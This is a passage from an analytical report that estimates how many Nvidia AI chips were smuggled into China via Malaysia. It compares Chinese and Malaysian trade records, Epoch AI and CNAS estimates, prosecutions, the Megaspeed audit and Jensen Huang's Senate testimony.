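Some innocent causes of the gap are hard to remove one by one, but they should also affect uncontrolled goods, which can therefore serve as a comparison. Fisman and Wei used toys this way in their study of antiques. For servers, storage drives are a reasonable choice because they are also computer equipment and valuable enough to send by air, but the chip controls do not cover them. If China records six times as many drives from Malaysia as Malaysia records sending, the server gap probably has little to do with smuggling.

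The comparison can be written as a difference between two log ratios:

D = ln(M/X) for servers − ln(M/X) for drives

For servers, ln(M/X) is about 1.85. For all goods in 2010, when China recorded twice as much as Malaysia, it was 0.70. If drives today had that ratio of 2, D would be about 1.15 (1.85 − 0.70), so the ratio for servers would be roughly three times the ordinary one. At the ordinary ratio, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of server exports would correspond to about $1.2 billion of Chinese imports, leaving $2.6 billion unexplained. The 2010 ratio is only a stand-in, since it is old and covers everything from palm oil to electronics.

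Other countries can also serve as a comparison. If Japan also records receiving far more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia records sending, then Malaysia probably undercounts its server exports in general. If China records receiving far more servers from several unrelated suppliers than those suppliers report sending, the error is more likely to be in the Chinese data.

A change in the law provides a further test, because freight, codes and trade routes have no particular reason to change on the same day. Malaysia's permit rule could have had several effects:

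| After July 2025 | China's recorded imports | Malaysia's recorded exports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders who had declared honestly begin to hide | Steady | Fall | Widens |
| Traders who had declared honestly stop shipping | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Traders who were already hiding stop shipping | Fall | Steady | Narrows |
| The gap comes from bookkeeping | Steady | Steady | Little change |

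Smuggling can therefore make the gap widen, narrow or stay the same after a stricter rule, so an analyst has to look at China's import records and Malaysia's export records separately. If China's imports fell while Malaysia's exports held steady, that would be strong evidence of smuggling, because it would suggest that the rule had stopped a trade that Malaysia never recorded. Several of these effects may have happened at once and partly cancelled out.

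The US rule of November 2026 allows another test. It restricts the supply of chips to Malaysia itself, so if smuggled AI servers account for the gap, China's recorded imports from Malaysia should fall over the following months as stocks run down. The rule should affect ordinary servers from Malaysian factories much less. Malaysia's review of possible illegal re-exports, which Alhadjri and Zain reported that month, could be more conclusive than any of these tests if officials compared individual export declarations with Chinese import records.

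### Smuggling that leaves no gap

The 2026 seizures also show how a smuggler could avoid creating a gap. Customs valued the 72 servers from June at RM52.9 million and the 30 from October at RM49.5 million, about $25 million in total. In both cases the exporter had described servers as components and the cargo was bound for another Asian country. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that officials did not name the destination of the October shipment, the maker of the chips or the country they came from. Neither seizure proves a shipment to China, and both happened after the period Juniewicz studied.

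Suppose, though, that the ten servers from the earlier example, worth $3 million, leave Malaysia for China under a similar description. What appears in the statistics depends on the rest of the paperwork (the table leaves out freight and insurance):

| Malaysian export declaration | Chinese import declaration | Gap on the server code | Gap across all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components to China, $3 million | Servers, $3 million | $3 million | None |
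| Components to China, $3 million | Components, $3 million | None | None |
| Components to China, $0.1 million | Servers, $3 million | $3 million | $2.9 million |
| Components to Thailand, $3 million | Servers, $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Servers to China, $3 million | Servers, $3 million | None | None |

In the first row, widening the codes to rule out an honest disagreement would also remove the evidence of smuggling. The method in the second row may be the easiest for the people involved, because the seller and the buyer can use the same false invoice at both ends. The two countries' records then match, even though the components they describe were never shipped.

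The last row covers smuggling in which no one deceives customs. The shipments that C4ADS and AEOW/INPACT found in trade data may belong here, since someone recorded them as exports. If the Chinese buyers also declared them, they left no gap. Investigators can find such shipments only by searching individual records for product names and companies. Mirror statistics don't reveal them, or servers that neither side declares.

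## Converting dollars into chips and checking the result

An analyst converts the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records into a number of chips by dividing it by a price per chip. Nobody knows the right price, and plausible choices change the count by a factor of four. Court cases, press reports and shipment records help show whether the count is believable.

### From dollars to chips

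The conversion needs three numbers besides the gap G: the share s of the gap that consists of smuggled AI servers, the declared server value p per AI chip, and the average computing power h per chip. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

chips = s × G / p

H100e = h × chips

The figures below are an illustration, not a published estimate. They use s = 1, which treats the whole gap as smuggling. The first three rows take their prices from Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling cases. For the largest case, Supermicro, the table lists $2.5 billion of servers, about 80,000 chips and 141,000 H100e, which works out to about $31,000 per chip and $18,000 per H100e. For Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, it lists $250 million and 10,000 H100s, or $25,000 each. The third row uses Megaspeed, another Singapore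 cloud company, which allegedly cannot account for 50,000 of the chips it imported.

| Assumption about the servers | Value per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case, half B200s | $31,250 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| Aperia case, all H100s | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Megaspeed case, 80 percent B200s | $34,000 | 94,000 | 209,000 |
| All H100s, declared at a resale price | $50,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
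| All H100s, declared at half of $25,000 | $12,500 | 256,000 | 256,000 |

The Supermicro and Aperia prices give roughly 100,000 to 130,000 chips, or 130,000 to 180,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's totals imply that each B200, a newer chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e. A B200 costs less than 2.5 times as much as an H100, so a larger share of B200s means fewer chips but more computing power for the same money. Epoch AI thinks that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. If most of the gap dates from 2024, the Aperia row is the better guide.

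These prices include the rest of the server, such as memory, casing and the assembler's margin, so dividing by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips. If other parts made up a quarter of a Supermicro server's value, for example, the bare chips would cost about $23,400 each and the same gap would imply 137,000 of them. Servers without AI chips also inflate the count unless the analyst lowers s. The comparison with ordinary trade in the previous section left $2.6 billion unexplained, which would reduce the Supermicro row to 83,000 chips.

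The chip estimate also depends on which price the Chinese importer declares. In *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, Liu describes a $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each, which an appliance company in eastern China placed through a chip broker in Malaysia. That is $50,000 per chip, twice the Aperia price, and Epoch AI puts resale prices generally at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. An importer who declares the full resale price inflates the estimate, while one who understates the price to save value-added tax lowers it.

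Three cases in Epoch AI's table work out at exactly $25,000 per chip. This suggests that Epoch AI used a standard price to convert between dollars and chips, which makes these cases weaker evidence for that price. Two other cases provide better checks. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

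The 2026 seizures in Malaysia provide another check. The customs values reported by The Straits Times and Fortune work out to roughly $180,000 per server for those from June and about $407,000 for those from October. If each server held eight chips, which is only an assumption, that would be about $23,000 and $51,000 per chip.

### Estimates built from cases and sellers

Two research groups have estimated the total number of smuggled chips without using mirror statistics. The earlier estimate is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

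The CNAS researchers simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large volumes directly from server builders, and re-export part of them. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some sellers told reporters that smugglers labelled shipments as tea or toys, which no reasonable set of customs codes for computers would catch.

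Epoch AI's model of April 2026 approaches the total from two directions. One side starts from known diversion cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for another 39 percent. A simplified version of the calculation shows how the model gets from the cases to a total:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints leave about 191,000 H100e.
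2. It discounts all the reports for errors, keeping about 80 percent, or 153,000 H100e.
3. It assumes that reporters and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's simulation draws each of these inputs at random many times and has a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can produce nearly all of that spread. In the simplified version, a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch AI's range for the rate runs from 10 to 80 percent, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent. There is no direct evidence for the rate, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

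The other side of the model starts from the Chinese grey market and, like CNAS, multiplies the number of sellers by how many chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then raises the result because it thinks only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. For 2025 it widens the range for the number of sellers and allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking H20 sales. This side of the model gives about 700,000 H100e in total.

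Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion cases, to get its headline estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. The 90 percent interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than that of either simulation because high draws from one are often averaged with low draws from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two simulations have different errors, but both rely heavily on the same press investigations, and five of the smuggling cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables.

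The agreement between research groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the estimates rely on the one from CNAS. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for 2024, close to the CNAS figure, but it took its seller numbers for that year from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to get 452,000 H100e through 2025. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or their sales, the other two estimates are probably off in the same direction.

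### Why the gap must not be added

Epoch AI's total covers chips physically smuggled into China by any route in 2024 and 2025, the same two years as Juniewicz's trade data. The Malaysian gap, which covers only one route, would be between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median if it represents 130,000 to 180,000 H100e.

Adding the chips implied by the trade gap to Epoch AI's 660,000 would count the same chips twice. The $120 million order Liu describes is already in Epoch AI's table. If the Malaysian seller hid those servers from customs and the Chinese buyer declared them, they are also in the trade gap. Servers that no reporter or prosecutor has heard of can also be counted twice, because Epoch AI scales up its known cases to cover them.

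If the gap really consists of smuggled AI servers, it is therefore a minimum for the total. That minimum is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so it neither contradicts the model nor narrows that interval. An analyst could get a more useful minimum by adding up the gaps for Thailand, Singapore, Viet Nam and other likely routes. This works if the gaps are all measured by country of origin or all by country of consignment, because China then assigns each shipment to a single country. The sum would still leave out servers that both sides declared falsely or not at all.

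### Shipments and inventories

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth $13.4 million, about 0.4 percent of the gap. They averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one AI server. C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents mention explicitly, so it would miss a server declared as "computer components." It says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

More basically, the figures differ because C4ADS searched recorded exports, while the gap consists of imports with no matching export record. The two methods could both be right and have almost no shipments in common. C4ADS also included shipments from Viet Nam and India. Scaling up its $13.4 million would therefore not test the $3.2 billion.

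Shipment records have the advantage of naming companies, though not always the important ones. For chips flown to China on Malaysia Airlines, AEOW/INPACT could identify the freight forwarder but not the Malaysian supplier. The group also found A100 chips that Malaysian companies had imported from India in 2024. These imports would not appear in the Taiwanese export series that journalists relied on to track supplies into Malaysia.

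Another kind of check compares a company's imports with the chips inspectors can find. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, which Huang founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited its sites and found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. At Megaspeed's average price, the missing chips would be worth $1.7 billion, more than half the Malaysian gap.

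But a chip missing from a data centre may be in a warehouse. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more Megaspeed warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found in the warehouses. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch AI's list of known cases shrinks from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e.

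Grunewald also mentions a much larger allegation, from two people who know Alice Huang. They said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody knows how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. The price works out at $31,250 per chip, the same as in the Supermicro case, so someone may have calculated one figure from the other.

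### What prosecutors allege

Indictments name particular deliveries, but their totals may not be the amount that reached China. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is the value of servers sold to a front company. Epoch AI finds only $510 million that the indictment explicitly says reached China, all in April and May 2025. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives $150 million for the same two months. The two figures contain the same digits, so one may be a typing error. At the Supermicro price, $510 million is about 16,000 chips and $150 million is about 5,000.

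The indictment also alleges that the front company could not have stored or used most of what it bought. Grunewald says the buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centres. The same kind of physical limit made the Malaysian oil figures suspicious. This mismatch is good evidence of diversion, but many of the servers may never have entered Malaysia, so they do not help explain the gap.

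*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracking chips by radio, summarises two other US cases that directly involve Malaysia. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through the same two countries with false end-user papers.

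Even if every Earthmade server had gone through Malaysia in 2024 or 2025, the case would account for only about a tenth of the gap. Some of the servers held RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming chips, so converting their value at H100 prices would be wrong. Earthmade is also absent from Epoch AI's table, which dates from five months before the arrest. Cases that become public so late are one reason to think the known ones are only part of the total.

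Most of the chips in Epoch AI's table are counted on the basis of accusations that no court has yet tested. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In November 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

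### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) describes years of similar assurances. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China.

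Huang's admission that smuggling happens does not help to choose between 64,000 and 256,000 chips. Nvidia may not know how many chips are smuggled. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Huang called the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build the servers and sell them to data centres or cloud companies.

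Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when the company would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Accounts of the hearing differ on when Huang first knew of a problem. NPR reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into possible diversion by Megaspeed, while The Straits Times reports that Huang became aware of possible diversion in 2025. Nvidia says it followed the export rules.

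### What Malaysia's review could establish

Malaysian officials could answer questions that researchers cannot answer from the published statistics. The government is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported. The wider review that Alhadjri and Zain reported covers chips that entered or passed through the country.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a check can work. Investigators compare the licence and invoice with the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived, then visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the inventory. The server that turned up in Shanghai would be a natural place to start, since TechSpot reported that its manufacturer said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia. Officials could look for the import declaration,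 find the company that received the server, and see whether anyone declared an export.

If the servers are still in Malaysia, they cannot be part of the gap. If they are gone and nobody filed an export declaration, someone probably hid the export, though officials would need other evidence that the servers went to China. If the exporter honestly declared them as going to China but used another product code, that would support the bookkeeping explanation for at least some of the gap.

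Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks alone as low, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. Inspections are better but not foolproof. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried copied serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines work and that nobody has tampered with the labels.

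The review's legal findings could be misleading for shipments made before Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025, because a trader could then break US law without breaking that rule. To explain the gap, officials would have to publish what the export declarations said, including the product code, value and destination, as well as whether the shipments were legal.
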